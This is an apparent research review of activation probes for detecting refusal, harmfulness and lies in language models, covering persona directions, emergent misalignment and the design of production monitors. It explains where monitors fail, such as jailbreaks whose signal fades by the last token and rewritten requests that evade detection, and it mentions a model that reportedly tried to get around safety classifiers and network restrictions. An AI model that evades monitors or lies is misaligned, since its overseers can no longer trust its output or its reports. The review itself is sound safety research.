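The position of the gate is less certain. Zhong and Li added the persona vector at a late layer, so it could only affect later processing. Their results show that a persona can override a refusal signal that has already formed, but a persona set by an ordinary prompt might also change how the signal forms. Early refusal steering failed, but that doesn't settle the question. In Llama, the steering produced replies that the researchers counted as compliant but that contained almost no harmful information, and they acknowledge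 that the steering may have caused a separate fault.

When the compliant persona was strengthened, 56 per cent of Llama's replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and 42 per cent were compliant, which suggests that the intervention also caused general damage. Direct overlap may contribute too, since the persona vector points slightly away from refusal.

A more natural experiment would set the persona with a prompt and record the harmfulness score at the end of the request and the refusal score at successive layers. If both scores stayed normal while the model complied, that would support the late gate well. If the refusal score was low from the start, the persona would be acting earlier.

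### Detecting lies from deceptive characters

If the same persona produces many kinds of lie, a direction that separates deceptive from honest characters should detect lies it was not trained on. Mahadik and Skapars tested this in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They computed the direction as the difference in means between eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker.

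This direction detected deception to some extent in five other datasets without training on them. Mahadik and Skapars also reduced each activation to its scores on the three main axes of variation among the characters and trained probes on those scores. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. Adding sycophantic characters to the set improved transfer between deception and sycophancy, as we would expect if the two had a common source. But Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the groupings they found reflect real persona states or the way they chose the characters.

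The advantage of the three axes did not hold in a larger model. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method for Llama-3.3-70B and found an average transfer AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on full activations from one dataset. They also added four characters who falsely deny knowledge and six honest counterparts, some of whom really don't know the answer. A single direction derived from the extended set reached 0.916.

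It also transferred better than single-dataset probes on two of the other three models in Liars' Bench. The random limit in this table is the AUROC that only 2.5 per cent of random directions exceed:

| Model | Persona direction's advantage over single-dataset probes | Identical denials: random limit | Identical denials: best persona direction | Identical denials: knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
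| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.184 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | +0.094 | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.175 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.106 | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |

In Qwen, the persona direction averaged 0.453, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen had fully adopted the assigned persona in only 28 per cent of replies under the original instructions. Al Zami and colleagues rewrote the instructions and raised this to 69 per cent, about the same as Llama, but the average rose only to 0.469. Weak role-play therefore doesn't explain the failure. Much of the failure came from a dataset of false denials of hazardous knowledge. Without that dataset, the direction scored 0.674, compared with 0.608 for single-dataset probes.

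One result from Llama fits the common-source hypothesis especially well. With the false denials excluded, a direction computed by contrasting sycophantic characters with blunt or critical ones had a transfer AUROC of 0.936, slightly higher than the extended direction's 0.917, even though none of the characters used to compute it was chosen for being deceptive. Something about an ingratiating manner seems to accompany many kinds of lie, and it might be a persona or a style of speaking. When Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama along the extended direction, it disclosed unfavourable facts less often, but its answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters.

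The advantage over other probes is smaller than the first comparison suggests. Without the false denials, probes trained on all the other datasets together did as well as the extended direction. On a separate set of Llama's lies, an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.971, compared with 0.977 for the extended direction. Persona directions may therefore help mainly by avoiding the peculiarities of a single dataset, which varied training data can also do.

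### What a character says and what the model knows

A persona direction can also respond to the words that a character typically uses. When Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from only the ten new characters, it flagged 88 per cent of false denials and 95 per cent of honest ones, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials. When true and false denials had the same wording, no persona direction clearly beat the random limit on Llama, Gemma or Qwen, though one did on Mistral.

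They therefore built a second direction from what the model knows. It used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. The researchers inserted the same denial as the reply to every question:

knowledge direction = mean(answer known) − mean(answer unknowable)

The reply is false in the first group and true in the second. Its wording is the same in both, so the direction can't be telling them apart by detecting a phrase such as "I do not know". The direction separated true from false denials clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

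This is good evidence that the persona direction misses something, but weaker evidence that the second direction detects knowledge. A classifier using only the text told the two groups of questions apart 95 per cent of the time, and the true and false denials in the test still answered different questions. On the models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 for Llama, narrowly beating the random limit of 0.824, but failed for Mistral, at 0.440.

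False denials also raise a conceptual problem for persona-based detection. A model that has the answer might adopt the persona of someone who doesn't. Al Zami and colleagues, citing Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), note that the model could then deceive the user even though the character sincerely says what it believes. A persona direction could correctly indicate that the character is sincere and still miss the lie. Detecting the lie would require finding the knowledge that the model has but the character lacks.

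### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence that one change can affect many behaviours comes from emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly more broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain this through personas in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate characters who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice leads the model to imitate those characters more, because doing so makes the training answers more likely, and the model adopts their other behaviour too.

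Wang and colleagues compared sparse-autoencoder features in OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training. The most influential feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model caused misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. In their main comparison, the feature's activation increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

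After fine-tuning on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as broadly misaligned as the version that had been. Losing the ability to refuse therefore doesn't cause this misalignment, and the persona must affect more than refusal.

Strengthening the toxic-persona feature, however, led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause such errors. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive but showed no misalignment on the main test, even though the toxic-persona feature had become more active. Several personas with different combinations of traits fit these results better than a single scale from good to evil.

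Several studies have looked for a mechanism common to separately fine-tuned models:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that activations at three common locations can partly substitute for one another between such models.
- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed parameters identified from one kind of harmful training. This often reduced the emergent misalignment that another kind later caused.

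Both suggest common machinery for harmful output, but neither result shows that the machinery represents a persona.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found limits to this shared mechanism. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned replies from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the code-trained model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3 per cent. A single direction for all emergent misalignment can't explain that increase.

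Li and colleagues also dispute the persona explanation. Fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts that resembled their training data, as measured in the original model's activations. Across four models, the correlation between misbehavior and distance from the training data averaged −0.75, compared with −0.08 when a prompt told the original models to be evil. But the prompted results ranged from −0.66 in Olmo, where the prompted character followed nearly the same pattern as the fine-tuned model, to +0.69 in Gemma. The results count against a complete and permanent change of character, but a persona that appears mainly on prompts resembling the training data could also produce them.

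### Overlap with refusal, harmfulness and honesty

The evidence that emergent misalignment uses the same directions as refusal is indirect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) subtracted a pretrained model's activations from those of its chat version on insecure code, toxic replies and refusals of toxic requests, then compared the main axes of difference across the three kinds of text. The axis with the strongest positive match between insecure code and toxic replies also had the strongest negative match between insecure code and refusals. The paper takes this as evidence that training on insecure code strengthens misaligned replies and weakens refusal along the same dimension. But the procedure leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary, so a negative match could mean the same as a positive one unless the researchers fixed the signs separately.

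*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and accepting correction tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with the directions for sycophancy and power-seeking. This pattern was clearest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. It suggests some overlap between the representations of honesty and harmlessness, though each direction might also contain a general contrast between desirable and undesirable conduct.

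For deception, the evidence is mainly behavioural. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that emergent misalignment extended to lying under pressure. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how harmful models were and how harmful they rated themselves, and attributes it to a shared alignment state. The correlation shows that training changed both measures together, but not that the models represent them along the same direction.

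### What a change of character can explain

Personas are a good explanation for links between behaviours that appear when a model's character changes. They explain how a direction derived from sycophantic characters can detect lies, and why narrow training can produce both bad advice and dishonesty. They could also explain some side effects of steering, if pushing a model towards compliance also makes it more like a compliant person in other ways.

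A persona can't explain differences that arise while the character stays the same. The ordinary assistant refuses some harmless requests and answers some that it represents as harmful. It can also give the same denial to two questions when the denial is true for one and false for the other. These cases depend on how the model represents the particular request or fact, so the model needs signals for harmfulness and knowledge in addition to any persona.

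Researchers can build a persona direction from the difference between the average activations of deceptive and honest characters. Deceptive characters lie more, so this difference will contain any signal for lying. A persona direction that detects lies may therefore be an ordinary lie direction mixed with style, rather than evidence that the persona is an earlier cause. Zhong and Li's interventions avoid some of this problem by measuring a different behaviour, but they concern only refusal.

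Characters with unusual combinations of traits could help separate the possibilities. A candid extremist might tell the truth and help with anything, while a corrupt official might refuse harmful requests but lie about the reason. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that deception probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says, so a sincere extremist should not trigger them. Researchers could vary honesty and willingness to help independently across many such characters, give each the same requests, and check that the model played each part. If the lying and refusal signals were still correlated, they would share something beyond the usual tendency of dishonest characters to be compliant. If the signals became independent, that tendency would explain much of their earlier correlation.

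## What separate encodings mean for monitors with several purposes

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. A developer may want one system to catch several kinds of trouble, such as harmful requests, lies and deliberate underperformance. There are three basic designs, and each makes a different assumption about the model's representations:

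| Design | When it raises an alarm | What has to be true of the representations |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for everything | The score along a single direction passes a threshold | Every kind of trouble moves activations the same way along that direction |
| One probe trained on pooled data | The probe's score passes a threshold | Some rule that the probe can learn separates every kind of trouble from harmless cases, even if the kinds don't share a direction |
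| A set of specific probes | Any one probe passes its own threshold | Each kind of trouble has a readable signal, which may or may not overlap with the others |

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much separate signals weaken each design. Suppose a model represents four kinds of trouble along four orthogonal directions. Scores along each direction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each kind of trouble raises the score along its own direction by 4. The developer accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless cases.

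A probe for one kind needs a threshold of 2.33, which 1 per cent of harmless scores exceed. With Φ(*x*) again the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, the probe catches

Φ(4 − 2.33) = Φ(1.67) ≈ 95 per cent

Averaging the four directions and rescaling the result to unit length gives a direction with a cosine of 1/2 to each of them. Each kind of trouble now raises the score by only 2, while the noise stays the same. The averaged direction catches

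Φ(2 − 2.33) = Φ(−0.33) ≈ 37 per cent

With four specific probes, the developer can allow each one false alarms on 0.25 per cent of harmless cases, which requires a threshold of 2.81. Each probe catches

Φ(4 − 2.81) = Φ(1.19) ≈ 88 per cent

and the set raises false alarms on 1 − 0.9975⁴, or about 1 per cent, of harmless cases. Splitting the allowance for false alarms therefore costs 7 percentage points, whereas averaging the directions costs 58.

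A linear probe trained on equal amounts of all four kinds would learn the averaged direction, so it would also catch 37 per cent. A nonlinear probe could learn to respond when any one of the four scores is high, which would make it about as good as the specific probes. So separate representations are a problem for pooled linear probes in particular.

The signals may also be correlated. If every pair of directions has a cosine of *c*, each kind of trouble raises the averaged score by 2√(1 + 3*c*), which gives these results:

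| Cosine between the four directions | Increase in the averaged score | Caught by the averaged direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 95% |

The four specific probes catch at least 88 per cent in every row. Their combined false alarm rate never exceeds 1 per cent, and it falls as the signals become more correlated, because several probes tend to fire on the same harmless case. Cosines measured in real models can't simply replace those in the table, since real activations vary far more along some dimensions than others.

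Averaging also works better when a reply has more than one kind of problem. If a reply triggers two of the four orthogonal signals, the averaged score rises by 4 and the monitor catches 95 per cent of such replies. At least one of the two relevant specific probes would fire on about 99 per cent of them.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

In the orthogonal example, the averaged direction misses most of what it should catch, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.92. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found similar gaps between AUROC and detection rate in real monitors. At thresholds set for 5 per cent false alarms, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64 per cent of high-stakes inputs, and one with an AUROC of 0.935 caught 72 per cent of the refusals it was meant to predict.

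Another monitor predicted whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold intended to give 5 per cent false alarms. Thresholds intended to give 10 per cent false alarms on this task gave 19 to 20 per cent on the test data. Before the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases, so Gao treats this result as insufficiently supported.

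False alarms also accumulate over a long task. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks will interrupt about 40 per cent of harmless tasks. If the four probes together have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate at each check, the rate over ten checks is almost 10 per cent. Keeping the rate for the whole task at 1 per cent would require each probe to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.025 per cent per check. Each probe would then catch only about 70 per cent of the cases it is meant to detect at any one check.

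Setting such strict thresholds takes a lot of harmless data. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 1 per cent needs 299 cases, and 0.25 per cent needs 1,197. A developer with several probes can avoid needing 1,197 cases by putting the probes' scores on a common scale and calibrating the highest score as a single alarm, for which 299 cases are enough to certify a 1 per cent limit. With either method, the harmless data must resemble the cases the monitor will be used on.

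### Why a refusal monitor misses what the model accepts

The refusal score just before the reply mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, so a monitor that reads it mainly flags requests the model would have declined anyway.

Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a refusal monitor flags 940 of those and 5 of the 50 that the model answers. The monitor catches 94.5 per cent of all harmful requests, but only 10 per cent of the ones the model answers, where an alarm could have prevented harm. Testing the monitor on a standard collection of harmful requests would hide this weakness.

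Adding the harmfulness and refusal scores can make the model's two kinds of error look the same. If the signals are orthogonal and each has a strength of 4 when present, a harmful request that the model answers and a harmless one that it refuses both score 4/√2, or about 2.8, along the averaged direction. The highest scores, (4 + 4)/√2 or about 5.7, go to harmful requests that the model correctly refuses. With separate scores, high harmfulness and low refusal would indicate a harmful request that the model is about to answer, while the opposite pattern would indicate an unnecessary refusal.

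A monitor can still use the position just before the reply. Rodríguez and colleagues read harmfulness there in models that had tools and rarely refused. However, the monitor's training labels need to record whether each request is harmful, and the examples need to include harmful requests that the model answers.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that uses the model's representation of harmfulness rather than refusal. It calculates the harmfulness score described earlier, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to find the two centres, and classifies a request as harmful if the score is positive. The model has already computed the activations, so the detector adds almost no computation.

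They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly. The column for attacks averages the results for three kinds of attack on the models' safety training:

| Model | Detector | Harmful requests that succeeded through attacks | Plain harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
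|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 80.5 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | 52.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 85.3 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 76.2 | 54.6 | 91.6 |

With each attack counted separately, Latent Guard did better in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. It did worse on one kind of attack for Llama-3, one kind of attack for Qwen2, and plain harmful requests that Qwen2 answered. It missed 45 per cent of the plain harmful requests that Qwen2 answered and 41 per cent of those that Llama-3 answered, so reading harmfulness helps only when the model has encoded the request as harmful.

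Latent Guard did much worse on data unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions caught 34 and 32 per cent of unsafe messages, compared with 47 per cent for Llama Guard 3. The Llama-2 version caught 73 per cent but wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions caught 20 to 53 per cent of each category of harmful text. Adding a small number of examples (such as 50) from the relevant category raised these rates to between 83 and 96 per cent.

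That improvement fits the earlier finding that harmfulness directions vary by category. Even a detector with one purpose may need examples of each kind of harm. But these results cover only harmful text, so they don't rule out that the added examples also made the detector flag more harmless text, as the Llama-2 version did on ToxicChat.

The average harmfulness score barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples to comply with harmful requests, so Latent Guard would still have flagged those requests. A refusal direction computed after this training still caused refusals, so the refusal signal may have survived too.

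### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A security analyst studying a malicious program may make requests that use much of the same vocabulary as those of a criminal who wants to deploy one. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart, using 450 pairs in which both requests share a topic but one calls for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. The main test used 70 of these pairs and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

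The probes learned from broad collections in which harmful requests mostly concern dangerous topics and harmless ones do not. They had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on other broad data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 pairs. The thresholds transferred badly too:

| Detector, trained without the matched pairs | Matched harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means from broad data | 94–100% | 69–99% |
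| Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers from broad data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two methods that adjust for the spread of activations, using 43 categories of request | 87–97% | 13–26% |

Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95 per cent of harmful requests in separate data. With the difference of means, the threshold also gave very few false alarms on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain dangerous-sounding words. The matched harmless requests scored much higher than those questions, so most of them exceeded the threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 matched requests.

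The probes still detected some of the difference between harmful and legitimate work. The harmful request scored above its partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, but no single threshold worked well across topics. Even when Schwarz chose the difference-of-means threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23 to 33 per cent.

Training probes on matched pairs raised their AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995, and these probes scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. However, text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.865 to 0.955, and activations added no measurable information to them on the main set. Language models wrote the pairs, so both kinds of classifier may have learned how such models phrase harmful and harmless requests.

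It's also unclear how far the transfer failures apply to detectors that read only one token. The difference-of-means probe took the highest value of each activation dimension across the whole request, which may make it especially sensitive to individual words. The better results with 43 categories suggest that broader training data and a better fitting method can reduce the problem without requiring a separate probe for every topic.

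### Signals that disappear by the last token

Probes that read only the last token before the reply have a different weakness. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes caught about 95 per cent of new harmful requests, but only 64 to 87 per cent of the same requests adapted to get past the models' safety training. They also flagged 23 to 36 per cent of harmless XSTest questions.

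In the missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe gave a high score at the tokens of that request but a low score at the end. The model had therefore represented something the probe could recognise, but the monitor was reading the score at the wrong tokens. Using the highest score from any token caught every attack but also flagged every XSTest question. A detector that modelled how activations changed over the request caught 97 to 98 per cent of the attacks and flagged 6 to 15 per cent of the questions.

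Each probe first reduced the activation to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 made little difference in two models and lowered detection in OLMo-3. A larger pooled probe may not find a signal if using that signal doesn't help it fit its training data.

### After the model changes

Developers often update a model without retraining its monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe, without retraining them, on updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2 per cent of tests. Low-rank fine-tuning did so in 43 per cent, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54 per cent.

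Such drops affected 57 per cent of the tests for privacy probes, 36 per cent for harmfulness and 8 per cent for a monitor called "refusal-compliance". The "refusal-compliance" labels come from XSTest and record whether a prompt is safe or unsafe, not whether the model refused it. The harmfulness and "refusal-compliance" monitors therefore both learned a form of harmfulness, from different datasets, and the gap between them does not show that refusal signals are more stable than harmfulness signals.

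AUROC again understated the practical loss. Across all updates, the harmfulness probes' AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

These failures may be consistent with the stability of Latent Guard, because Zhao and colleagues measured the average score of harmful requests at the instruction token after one narrow kind of training, whereas Duan measured how well probes at the last token still separated two groups after several kinds of training. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal rather than destroyed it. In a smaller set of 111 cases that needed repair, realigning the new activations without labels was enough every time. A developer with a set of specific probes would still have to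 check each one after an update, because one may fail while others still work.

### Asking the model to classify first

How much the signals overlap can also depend on what the model is doing when the monitor reads it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) copied the model's state after the user's message, added a short instruction to the copy to classify the message, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. They then discarded the copy, so the instruction did not affect the reply.

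On datasets left out of training, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the probe's average AUROC by 0.038 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its limit. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well in Llama and Gemma. Naming the real categories helped mainly at strict thresholds.

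In Gemma, probes trained on malicious inputs from some sources had an AUROC of 0.74 on another source without the instruction and 0.93 with it. David and Fomin conclude that the instruction aligns directions that otherwise differ between sources. If so, a low cosine between two kinds of harmful input isn't a fixed limit on pooling them, since an instruction may lead the model to combine them. But a gain from meaningless labels makes it unclear what the probe detects, and the experiment tested malicious inputs, not lies.

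### Monitors in use at AI companies

Google has published the most detailed account of activation monitors for a commercial model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect one kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. These are some of their results:

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on harmless security questions | Harmful requests missed, short prompts | Harmful requests missed, very long prompts | Harmful requests missed, several turns |
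|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a harmful request of 100 tokens would make up about one part in 9,000 of a prompt that long. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Taking a maximum gives harmless text more chances to cause a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate depends on the probe's design. A linear probe that used the maximum of a running average raised false alarms on 13.6 per cent of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2 per cent for the selected probe.

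Even with a single target, the probe gave false alarms about ten times as often on harmless security questions as on ordinary prompts. It also missed 42 per cent of requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues found that no detector was best on every kind of data, and that performing well across different kinds required both a suitable probe design and varied training data. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini that draw on this work.

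They got the best balance of cost and accuracy from a cascade, which accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends uncertain cases to a language model. Passing 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar cascade in which a first stage that needs little compute screens every exchange and a stronger classifier examines those it flags. It also reports that combining linear activation probes with external classifiers improved performance.

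In a cascade, false alarms at the first stage do less harm because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In the illustrative example with four orthogonal signals, if the first stage can flag about 8 per cent of harmless cases, the averaged direction catches 72 per cent of troublesome cases, up from 37. Four specific probes, each flagging 2 per cent of harmless cases, catch 97 per cent, up from 88. The 28 per cent that the averaged direction misses never reach the stronger classifier.

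OpenAI also reports, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that it added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards for GPT-5.6. According to a second-hand account from NeuralTrust, a security company that sells similar products, a probe screens all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for cyber misuse and passes flagged conversations to a language model.

The same companies also look for misconduct by the models. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes separate misalignment monitoring whenever the deployed model uses tools. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. Neither system is necessarily an activation monitor. Anthropic experimented with methods that examine the model's internals in its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, but this was an assessment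 before release rather than a monitor running on every conversation.

In these accounts, the activation monitors in use therefore target cyber misuse. The accounts suggest that a probe can be useful in practice for one well-defined problem, but they give little evidence about whether the same probe could also detect lying.

### The case for pooled training

Pooling is useful mainly because it may catch kinds of trouble nobody has listed. Suppose the four directions in the illustrative example have cosines of 0.5 with one another, and a fifth kind of trouble appears whose direction has the same cosine with each of them. The averaged direction catches about 58 per cent of the new kind, while the four specific probes together catch about 46 per cent. The averaged direction does better because it gives more weight to what the known kinds have in common. If the fifth direction is orthogonal to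 the others, both designs catch only about 1 per cent, the same as their false-alarm rate.

The results on lies give some support to pooling. Al Zami and colleagues found that training on several datasets improved lie detection on an unseen one. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that varied examples can remove misleading cues, such as compliance with instructions.

A probe trained on pooled data can catch new kinds of trouble only if they share a signal with the training data and the probe has learned that signal rather than a sum of separate ones. Good results on every training dataset don't establish this, as the pooled truth probes showed. To test it, a developer should omit an entire kind of trouble from training, choose the threshold without it, and count how many of the omitted cases the probe catches. The harmless cases should match the harmful ones in topic and wording, or the probe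 may do well by detecting the topic.

### The case for targeted probes

Targeted probes are the safer choice when signals are separate or when different alarms call for different responses. A developer might block a harmful request but send a suspected lie to a human reviewer. Separate probes also allow different thresholds, so the developer can accept more false alarms for a rare and dangerous kind of misuse than for a common and minor one.

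This design depends on listing the right kinds of trouble in advance and finding enough examples of each. The kinds also have to differ in the model's internal representations, not just in the datasets. Natarajan and colleagues found some advantage for probes matched to particular kinds of deception, but many of those probes gave similar scores. Each added probe takes up some of the permitted false alarms, so it has to catch cases that the existing probes miss. In the illustrative example, going from four orthogonal kinds of trouble to 16 lowers the detection rate from 88 to 78 per cent for specific probes and from 37 to 9 per cent for an averaged direction.

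The evidence is strong enough to justify monitoring harmfulness and refusal separately, since combining them hides the harmful requests that the model accepts. For lies, a reasonable start is one probe trained on varied lies and matched honest replies. A developer could then add a probe for a specific kind of lie, such as false denials of knowledge, if it catches more of those lies on new data without increasing the total number of false alarms.
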